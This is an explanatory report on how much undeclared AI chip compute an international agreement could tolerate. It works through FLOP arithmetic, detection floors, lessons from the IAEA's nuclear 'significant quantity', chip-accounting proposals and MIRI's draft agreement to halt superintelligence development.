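# How Much AI Compute Can Go Unaccounted for Under an International Agreement

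## What it means to leave some AI compute unaccounted for

Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several international agreements that would limit the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most would do this by controlling hardware. Companies train and run these systems on large numbers of specialised chips, whose calculating capacity is called "compute". Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because they are physical objects and few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in chip production. The parties to an agreement could therefore declare the chips they hold, allow them to be monitored and check one another's declarations.

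Suppose two rival states do so. State A declares 400,000 chips, but analysts in state B estimate from factory output, customs records and sales that A has 406,000. The missing 6,000 may be a clerical error or hardware for a secret programme, and the totals alone don't show which. The agreement will collapse at the first inventory if B treats every mismatch as a breach, but if B overlooks them all, A can build whatever it likes within the margin of error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work when they cannot trust others to do the same, so B's confidence in A's declaration also affects whether there is an agreement at all.

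The parties need to decide in advance how much missing compute would defeat the agreement's purpose. Nuclear inspectors use the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which they can no longer rule out that it could be made into a bomb, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI chips.

### Chips, operations and rates

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Gaming cards and ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, usually more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude this other hardware from their analysis and leave open whether it could also support a violation, so an inventory of accelerators may miss hardware that matters.

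Two of the units, FLOP and FLOP/s, look almost alike. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic operations performed, like the distance on a car's odometer. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them, like the reading on the speedometer. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP/s. An agreement can restrict either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two possible violations, a training run above a set number of FLOP and a data centre above a set capacity. It puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

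Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak compute of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A chip with three times that peak counts as 3 H100e. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and the connections between chips, which also affect what a cluster can train. Real workloads run below this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The fraction of the peak they reach is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable working figure for a large training run.

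At that utilisation, one H100e performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 chips about 290 days and 10,000 chips about 29 days. Converting a limit in FLOP into a number of chips therefore requires specifying how long the chips can run.

Training produces a model. Chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A single use takes little compute, but millions of users can keep a great many chips busy. The same chips can generally both train and run models, and a company can switch them between the two. A hall of chips that a state has declared for running chatbots could therefore train a forbidden model at night, and counting the chips would not reveal it.

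### Why the accounts never balance

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared (self-reported) uses of compute comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could include secret work at known data centres, or work at hidden data centres or on large, scattered collections of chips that nobody has reported. For the missing 6,000, "undeclared compute" means this hidden hardware, chips that exist but appear in neither a party's declarations nor outside monitoring.

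B's estimate of A's stock is a sum:

chips made in A + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired.

The gap is what remains after B subtracts A's declaration. Every term contains errors, and some have nothing to do with cheating. Chips go missing in transit and in warehouses, and owners scrap failed chips without recording their serial numbers. Smugglers move chips under false papers, so the records place them in the wrong country. Clerks miscount or enter a shipment twice. Companies also bought many chips before the agreement, when no rule required anyone to track them.

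That older stock deserves the most attention. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, hidden chips can only come from what existed when the agreement began. The starting inventory would be poor, since work they cite by the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Even a good inventory would leave many chips unaccounted for, because an error of 1 per cent in 20 million is 200,000 chips.

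The gap is also a poor measure of undeclared compute because it can be too large or too small. If B's analysts count a shipment twice, the gap will include chips that don't exist. Chips that reached A under false papers are missing from both B's estimate and A's declaration, so the gap can be zero even while a secret cluster is running.

### Activity limit, tolerance and detection floor

Whether unaccounted-for chips are harmless depends on what they could do and whether anyone could find them. Three numbers are involved, and they are easy to confuse.

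The activity limit is the size above which the agreement forbids an AI workload. For example, the agreement might forbid any training run above 10^25 FLOP. The parties choose the limit based on which systems they judge to be dangerous.

The tolerance is the largest stock of undeclared chips, measured in H100e, that can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. A covert project is a party's secret effort to do forbidden AI work on undeclared chips. Once the parties have decided how long such a project could last, they can calculate the tolerance from the activity limit.

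The detection floor is the smallest hidden facility or stock that inspectors and intelligence agencies can expect to find with their current methods. Negotiators cannot choose it, although money, access and better instruments may lower it.

States A and B can serve again, with invented figures throughout. Their agreement forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Both governments reckon that a covert project would come to light within 100 days, through an employee who talks or an inspection at short notice. In 100 days one H100e performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the smallest stock that could finish a forbidden run in time is

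10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 2,900 H100e.

The tolerance has to be just below that. The detection floor, the smallest hidden site that B's satellites and informants can find, is 10,000 H100e. The 6,000 missing chips (counting each as one H100e) fall between the tolerance and the detection floor. If they exist and are in one working cluster, they could complete the forbidden run in about 48 days, and B has no reliable way of finding them. A gap of this size could make the agreement fail. The agreement was already vulnerable before anyone compared the accounts, because its tolerance was below the detection floor.

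If the two states raise the activity limit tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and change nothing else, the tolerance rises to about 29,000 H100e. The same 6,000 chips would need about 480 days for a forbidden run, far longer than the project could expect to stay secret, so the gap is harmless. A single cluster large enough to matter would be nearly three times the size of the smallest that B can find. A could still try to divide 29,000 chips among three sites of about 9,700 each, all below that minimum, so it matters whether a limit applies to one site or to a whole country.

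The stricter version of the agreement also requires very accurate accounting. A stock of 2,900 chips is about 0.7 per cent of what A declared. Unless B's estimate is more accurate than that, B can infer almost nothing from a mismatch of this size.

The 100 days in the example are as much a policy choice as the 10^25 FLOP. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. If discovery takes 200 days instead of 100, a state needs only half as many chips to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the number that can be left unaccounted for also halves.

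Koopmanschap and Barten use one term, "compute threshold", for both the activity limit and the tolerance. They define it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and it can be either a total in FLOP or a rate in FLOP/s. Using one term suits their purpose, which is to find where each enforcement method stops working as the threshold falls. They call that point the "enforcement breaking point". The search for hidden chips reaches it when the tolerance drops to the detection floor, and they expect this search to break down before the monitoring of known chips or the tracking of new ones does. The invented detection floor of 10,000 H100e is close to their estimate for facilities that nobody is trying to hide.

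A tolerance can be set for reasons other than danger. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly so that verification does not intrude on smaller activities. Those activities go unexamined, whatever they might be capable of. Baker and colleagues also warn that even if inspectors prove a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, a separate analysis is needed to show that the rule addresses the original concern. This warning applies to the activity limit, because if the parties set it in the wrong place, the tolerance they derive from it will be wrong too, however good their inspectors are.

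### International commitments in late 2026

No government has had to answer B's question under the commitments made in the autumn of 2026, because neither of the two best-known texts includes a chip count or a compute limit.

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. Mascellino reports no chip count or cap on compute among these measures. The accord is voluntary and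 creates no new regulatory requirements. Only one government signed it, so there is no second state whose declaration anyone could check. Nvidia's sales records would be a natural starting point for a count of chips, but the accord does not commit the company to help with one. Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

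The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the statement was still open to endorsements. The United States and China are on neither list. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results, and reporting of serious incidents. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training.

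None of this involves an inventory of hardware. The Dutch version of the declaration uses the word "verification" once, in a list of matters that call for immediate results, and the Canadian version omits it from that list. The text doesn't explain what anyone would verify. The closest it comes to a tool for finding hidden compute is a promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both list whistleblowers among the ways to discover secret data centres. The French group CeSIA had a broader complaint, that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

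A third text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), comes closer to the problem. This statement of 21 September by 22 leaders and ministers, again with no American or Chinese leader among them, calls on the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Evaluators can establish whether a model has crossed such a threshold by testing it, without counting chips. But they can only test models they know about, and a covert project would hide its model from them, so the institution would still have to estimate how much hardware might be missing.

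Numerical limits on compute come only from the proposals of researchers and advocates. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these. Four specify a threshold, and the other four, which deal mainly with verification methods, do not.

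## The nuclear significant quantity and how far it carries over to chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium that state B has with chips. The recorded and measured amounts never match exactly, and someone has to decide how large a gap matters. The agency adopted figures for this in the late 1970s and still uses them, although critics have argued for more than thirty years that they are too high.

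### What the figure means

The IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, one SQ is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7 per cent in nature. Highly enriched uranium, at 20 per cent or more, can be used directly in a bomb, and its SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, needs further enrichment first, and its SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235.

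The figures include an allowance for waste. A state loses some plutonium when it turns plutonium oxide into metal and machines the metal into bomb parts, so it has to start with more than the finished weapon contains. The IAEA also warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Critical mass falls as density rises, so a designer who compresses the metal more needs less of it.

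An SQ is also not the minimum amount of plutonium needed to build a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that writers commonly describe it that way. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, object to the related habit of converting a stock in kilograms into an arbitrary number of bombs. A country with 80 kg of plutonium has ten SQs, but it might make more than ten weapons from them, or none.

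### Conversion time, detection time and the inspection calendar

To decide how often inspectors should visit, the IAEA also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested its processes on substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly.

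Detection time is the time inspectors have to notice a diversion before the material is ready. Under an earlier edition of the glossary, which also listed a target detection time for each class of material, detection time was supposed to roughly match conversion time. Cochran (2005) quotes that edition at length in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The table combines its targets with the current SQs and conversion times.

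| Material | One SQ | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
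| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A government could take a whole SQ at once or collect it in small amounts over many months. The IAEA calls these abrupt and protracted diversion. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors draw up a full balance of a plant's material and must be able to conclude that no SQ has gone missing since the last one. Between balances, they make shorter visits to catch an abrupt diversion before the state can use the material. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) says that a full balance is usually done once a year, and that the IAEA gives it more weight than the shorter visits in its overall evaluation.

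The quantity and the time together determine how often inspectors must visit. Suppose a plant could lose 1 kg of plutonium a month without anyone noticing. The loss would reach the SQ of 8 kg after eight months, so inspectors would have to complete their accounting within that period. If the SQ were 4 kg, they would have four months. This is the reasoning behind Moore's estimate that halving the plutonium SQ would require inspections about twice as often.

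Inspections of the most dangerous material are far enough apart for a state to make bomb parts between them. A state that removes 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after an inspection can have the parts in 7 to 10 days, and the inspectors return after a month. Cochran thinks the conversion time is about right, since the Los Alamos laboratory finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, but he finds the one-month target puzzling. He also doubts that a shorter target would help much, because the agency's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the United Nations Security Council, before anyone put pressure on the offender. He would instead forbid states without nuclear weapons to hold an SQ of such material. He notes that inspectors visit less often than even the existing targets require, because money is short and member states resist.

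### Where the values came from, and the quarrel over them

The agreements that states sign contain none of these numbers. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement commits inspectors to timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" but does not define the term. An advisory group of technical experts supplied figures in 1977, along with a detection time, a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. According to Cochran, the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. The uranium figures appeared in the agency's first glossary in 1980 and have not changed.

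*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) is the best-known criticism of the IAEA's significant quantities. Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, start from the Nagasaki bomb, which produced a 20-kiloton explosion from 6.1 kg of plutonium. They calculate that the same design with a 3 kg core would still have produced 1 kiloton. Better compression lowers the requirement to 1.5 kg for a moderately capable designer and 1 kg for a very capable one. They cite American tests in 1951 that reached about a kiloton with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium. On this basis they asked the IAEA to cut its figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

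Much of the disagreement is about assumptions, and a chip agreement would need its own version of each. One is how large an explosion counts as a bomb, and another is how skilled the builder is. Cochran and Paine assume a skilled builder because safeguards apply to countries such as Japan and Germany as well as to beginners, and because the key design information has been public for decades. They also reject the allowance for material wasted in manufacture, because a state can recover much of it. They want the SQ set well below the amount a weapon requires, because a state can take material from several places at once.

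Official American figures lie between the two positions. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, and Moore attributes the difference from the IAEA's 8 kg to different assumptions about the adversary. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-time government adviser, told the New York Times in 1994 that the IAEA should lower its figure to 4 kg, and perhaps somewhat further.

The values may also be inconsistent with one another. A 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, which Moore cites, compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. It concluded that the present values may require needlessly tight accounting for some materials and leave others too loosely controlled. For example, one SQ of uranium at the 20 per cent boundary weighs 375 kg. Cochran calculates that enriching it further would produce about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium,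 which is nearly three SQs under the rule for highly enriched material.

Cochran and Paine reprint the agency's defence. Its head of safeguards replied in 1994 that repeated reviews had considered the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found sufficient reason for a change. He added that the chance of detection does not drop sharply below 8 kg, since inspectors always have some chance of noticing a smaller loss. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, said that sophisticated designers could manage with less material, but that it was not clear terrorists could, and that announcing a lower standard would be a mistake. An official of a nuclear fuel company argued that plants would have to refit their instruments at ruinous cost, and that the agency should first get more countries to adopt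 the existing standard.

Mark's point is a weak defence of the IAEA's figures, because the agency's inspections exist to catch governments, which can hire good designers. The argument from cost is much stronger. Cochran and Paine describe a small fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year sticks in the machinery and the operator can measure this residue to within 10 per cent. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kg a year and nears 8 kg after five years, when the inspectors become seriously concerned. With an SQ of 1 kg, they would have to demand a shutdown and a clean-out in the first year. Cochran and Paine use this example to show how much material could vanish in the meantime, but it shows equally well what a stricter figure would cost the plant. An IAEA spokesman estimated in 1994 that a stricter figure could easily double the agency's annual inspection budget of $68 million.

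The same spokesman conceded that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, and said that its member states set the benchmarks. Moore describes a similar situation in 2025, in which the agency is chronically short of money, so any change to an SQ becomes a political fight among the governments that fund it. The 8 kg figure therefore reflects both how much plutonium is dangerous and how much accuracy governments will pay for. Negotiators on chips would do better to derive the tolerance from the danger alone and report the detection floor beside it. If the floor were higher than the tolerance, everyone could then see the shortfall.

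### When the measurement error exceeds the limit

In a reprocessing plant, where machinery chops up spent fuel, dissolves it and separates out the plutonium, there is nothing to count. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in tanks, powders and waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, give the arithmetic for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, using figures from Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there. The plant's capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium:

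800,000 kg × 0.01 = 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

A 1 per cent error in measuring 8,000 kg of material is 80 kg, or ten SQs. The accounts could therefore balance to within 1 per cent even if ten times the amount considered significant were missing.

Accounting can reliably reveal only losses well above 80 kg, because a loss must be much larger than the measurement error for inspectors to be fairly sure of catching it without raising many false alarms. For a plant of this size, Kuperman and colleagues put the smallest such loss at 246 kg, more than 30 SQs. The IAEA adopted a looser accounting goal, based on what its instruments could detect. It also relies on seals, cameras and surprise visits, but much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover.

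An innocent gap in the accounts can cause nearly as much trouble as a diversion. At a fuel plant in Tokai, also in Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Powder had stuck inside the sealed cabinets where the plant handled it, but the instruments for measuring the residue were too imprecise to rule out the diversion of at least one SQ. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. The operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public, then shut the plant and spent $100 million to clear out the old cabinets and install new ones. By November 1996 the gap was under 10 kg, still at least one SQ. The IAEA has never accused Japan of intending to divert any of the plutonium.

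### Chips compared with plutonium

Most of this trouble does not arise with chips, because they are separate objects. An inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and check for the same chips a year later. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with fresh fuel assemblies, which are far easier to account for than the contents of a tank. Better record-keeping can reduce the errors in a chip inventory. Doubling the size of a data centre does not make its chips harder to count in the way that enlarging a reprocessing plant makes its material harder to measure.

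The methods of concealing a diversion of nuclear material carry over to chips. Those the IAEA lists include using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection. A state could likewise fill its racks with dead or counterfeit chips, or move working ones from one data hall to another ahead of the inspectors. A chip count is therefore reliable only if the serial numbers are hard to copy and hard to move to another chip.

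The comparison fails because chips produce more compute the longer they run. A state with 4 kg of plutonium has half an SQ however long it waits, but half as many chips can finish the same training run in twice the time. The chips can then be used for another run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. The IAEA can list quantities and conversion times in separate tables, but a chip agreement has to define quantity and time together.

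A better nuclear counterpart is the centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. It too is a countable object that goes on producing, and its output depends on how many machines a state has, how good they are and how long they run. Cochran calculated how many a state would need to make one SQ of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium. It would take 2,711 of the early P1 model, 1,084 of its successor, the P2, 136 of the model he attributes to the European company Urenco, or 18 of an American research design. Starting from power-station fuel and accepting more waste, the state would need only 447, 179, 22 or 3. (A covert AI project that begins with a finished model, and trains it further, would save work in a similar way.)

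The IAEA's list of SQs has no entry for centrifuges, but a chip agreement needs that kind of figure. Cochran judges, from experience in Iran and North Korea, that a state can readily hide a plant of up to a few hundred centrifuges. With P1 machines and natural uranium, a plant that small would need many years to make one SQ, but with 136 Urenco machines it would need only one year. Such a figure can therefore fail as machines improve, because the number of machines that poses a danger can fall below the number inspectors can find, even if inspectors get no worse at finding them.

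Nuclear negotiators agreed on the event they wanted to prevent, and physics limits the disagreement over how much plutonium it would take. Plutonium behaves the same way in every country, and the IAEA's estimate differs from its sharpest critics' by only a factor of eight. Nothing comparable determines how much compute is dangerous, because models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in ability if their developers used different data and methods. States A and B therefore could not settle by measurement which of their two activity limits was right.

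Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock remains a threat indefinitely. A hidden stock of chips loses value if the owner cannot add to it, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them. But better training methods also let the same chips achieve more each year. The IAEA has left its significant quantity values unchanged for over four decades, although critics say they no longer reflect current knowledge of bomb design. A tolerance for chips would need regular revision from the start.

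Conversion time might be the easiest part of the nuclear system to transfer. The IAEA varies it with the form of the material, and a chip agreement could do the same. Chips already wired into a powered cluster would be the counterpart of plutonium metal. Chips boxed in a warehouse would have a longer conversion time, because their owner has to install, connect and cool them before training can begin. If negotiators also made assumptions as pessimistic as the IAEA's, they would assume that a covert building with power and cooling was ready and that the software worked. The main delays left would then be unpacking the chips and running the training.

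The IAEA uses the SQ chiefly to plan inspections at declared sites, whereas the tolerance for chips concerns hardware that is missing from the declarations altogether. Finding undeclared material and sites is a separate objective for the IAEA, and the accounts of a declared plant won't reveal an undeclared one. The IAEA's experience with secret sites is therefore a better guide for chips than its success in auditing known ones.

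### What nuclear verification suggests for chip accounts

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined that experience for lessons about AI. The record on declared material is good. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert an SQ from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although reports from Yugoslavia and South Korea described the diversion of tiny amounts. This is some support for keeping the 8 kg figure, though not strong support. Baker's finding relies on the literature, which would not include a diversion hidden within a large plant's measurement error.

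Inspectors have a worse record on secret sites, which they repeatedly missed under the older rules. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Iraq it had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War, and in the other three it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. States have since given the IAEA wider rights of access, but Baker still regards intelligence agencies as irreplaceable in finding such sites.

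Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI, concluding that the main difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. This would first require engineers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments to set up a limited verification system that they can expand quickly. The second condition is based on the history of nuclear inspection, in which every strong system grew out of a weaker one.

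In an appendix, Baker describes how inspectors could verify chip accounts. The aim is to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy proposal. States would declare every advanced AI chip, its location and its unique identifier, and would keep data-centre chips in approved places. Inspectors would then monitor each route by which a chip could disappear. At factories, they could monitor production machines, purchases of materials and everything that leaves the site. They could track shipments with cameras. They could also watch old chips being destroyed, or the rules could require a long period of storage before destruction, so that any stolen chips would be nearly worthless.

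Baker relies on random sampling for data centres. Inspectors choose identifiers from the declared list and ask to see those chips. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent away 3,000, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 300 have gone, the chance is about 26 per cent. As Baker notes, sampling works when the missing items are a reasonably large share of the total. A state that took a few hundred chips from each of many sites would be harder to catch at any one of them. Cochran and Paine saw the same danger in setting the SQ as high as a whole bomb's worth of material.

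Sampling can't find a chip that was never on the list. To find such chips, Baker turns to satellites, purchases of data-centre equipment, informants and short-notice inspections of suspicious places. Across all methods, Baker finds at least five layers of defence against the use of many chips at undeclared locations and tentatively calls the system highly reliable. That judgement seems too generous for the first years of an agreement. Several of the layers apply to chips that inspectors have followed from the factory or found on a declaration. Only the layers that search for hidden sites would cover chips that a state bought earlier and never declared, and those layers have the weakest record in nuclear verification.

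Cost looks like less of an obstacle for chips than for plutonium. Baker compares the roughly 2,900 field inspections the IAEA carried out in a year with estimates, current in 2023, of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which held advanced AI chips. By this rough calculation, inspecting the data centres would cost less than nuclear safeguards or a broadly similar amount, meaning up to ten times as much. If so, governments would have less reason to choose a lenient figure for chips to save on inspection costs, at least at declared sites.

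The appendix does not supply the figure. Baker's system has to establish that there are not "many" chips at undeclared locations, but the study does not put a number on "many". Baker lists six ways chips could go unaccounted for: false production figures, undeclared machines in a known factory, a secret factory, removal from a data centre or store, theft in transit, and faked destruction. Baker warns that if inspectors allowed the full tolerance on each route, the total could reach six times what the agreement can tolerate. Dividing the earlier example's 2,900 H100e equally would allow about 480 for each route.

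## What the agreement is for, and the limits proposed so far

Baker gave no number for "many", and no single number would suit every agreement. If states A and B have agreed to halt dangerous development and forbid every training run above 10^24 FLOP, the 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts could complete a forbidden run in about five days. If the two states only want notice of runs above 10^27 FLOP, the same chips would need 13 years to complete one, and B can ignore them. Other governments might let AI research continue and try to keep any cheat well behind the lawful researchers. For them, 6,000 hidden chips would be worrying if those researchers had 60,000 chips but trivial if they had 60 million.

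A halt needs an absolute tolerance, an amount of hidden compute that stays fixed however many chips the rest of the world has. An agreement that aims to keep cheaters behind can use a relative tolerance, a share of the compute in lawful use. Detailed proposals exist for both kinds of agreement, and a covert project that is tolerable under one proposal would defeat the purpose of the other within hours.

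### A halt and its fixed limits

The most complete draft agreement for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction, and they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

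The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP, which covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. The technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

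The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100e must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor, and states have 120 days to find such clusters and move them. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be lawful without monitoring, but adding a third would exceed the limit. Separate rules cover small sites that work together over a network. Large clusters remain legal as long as inspectors can verify what they do.

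Scher and colleagues argue that states still need to hunt for old chips even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on their share of the total. This must be right for a halt, since a forbidden run takes a certain number of operations and a hidden cluster will finish it just as quickly however many chips the rest of the world has.

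### Why MIRI's numbers are so low

MIRI's team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses the number of training operations as a proxy. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be catastrophic, so the team chose one slightly below the compute used to train some strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team expects models trained within the limit to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, but wants a buffer in case algorithms improve. It notes that arms treaties have also set limits below what states already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

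The reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP would let the technical body watch the runs just above it and tighten the rules if developers were getting more capability from the same compute. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, and a hobbyist is unlikely to train a larger one by accident. The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. An agreement can't stop people from running these models, but it might stop them from making large improvements to them.

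The 16-chip limit has to be low enough to make a forbidden training run impractical, but high enough to spare ordinary owners and give inspectors some chance of enforcing it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals had that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and the use of 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's peak rate, and they call these assumptions optimistic but realistic. They also say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100e.

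By the same arithmetic, though, 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in only about ten weeks. A small company with two servers could therefore break one of the draft's prohibitions without owning a cluster it has to declare. The hardware limit is much better suited to enforcing the limit on training new models than the limit on improving existing ones.

Hidden clusters are a more serious problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably relatively easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find. But at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1,000 H100e would complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days, and 100 H100e would do it in less than ten months. A state could therefore break the central prohibition with a cluster that the drafters are not sure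 anyone can find.

Besides controlling chips, the draft agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to reveal secret work. The buffer between the legal limit and the dangerous level provides further protection. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e would need almost eight years to reach it, so a breach of the legal limit would not yet be a disaster. Negotiators for a halt would do well to calculate two tolerances, one for the legal limit and one for their best guess at the dangerous level. The difference between them is the margin for undetected cheating. This margin can't be measured in advance, because nobody knows where the danger begins, and it shrinks as algorithms improve.

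### The objection that 16 chips are harmless

Some readers of the draft think the hardware limit is far too strict. One objection begins with the largest training runs of the time, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 1,981 years, to repeat one. No agreement will last that long. A cluster of this size would also lack the memory to train such a model at all.

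MIRI replies that the draft is meant to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, which are 500 times smaller, and that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time. Dividing 1,981 years by 500 and then by two gives about two years, the draft's figure.

This settles the arithmetic but not which training run the agreement should prevent. The objector's proposal is close to MIRI's. It sets the limit so that an unmonitored cluster would need about 50 years to match a leading model, even with algorithms that need a tenth as much compute as today's. That gives a limit of 64 H100s. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic lowers it to 32, twice MIRI's limit.

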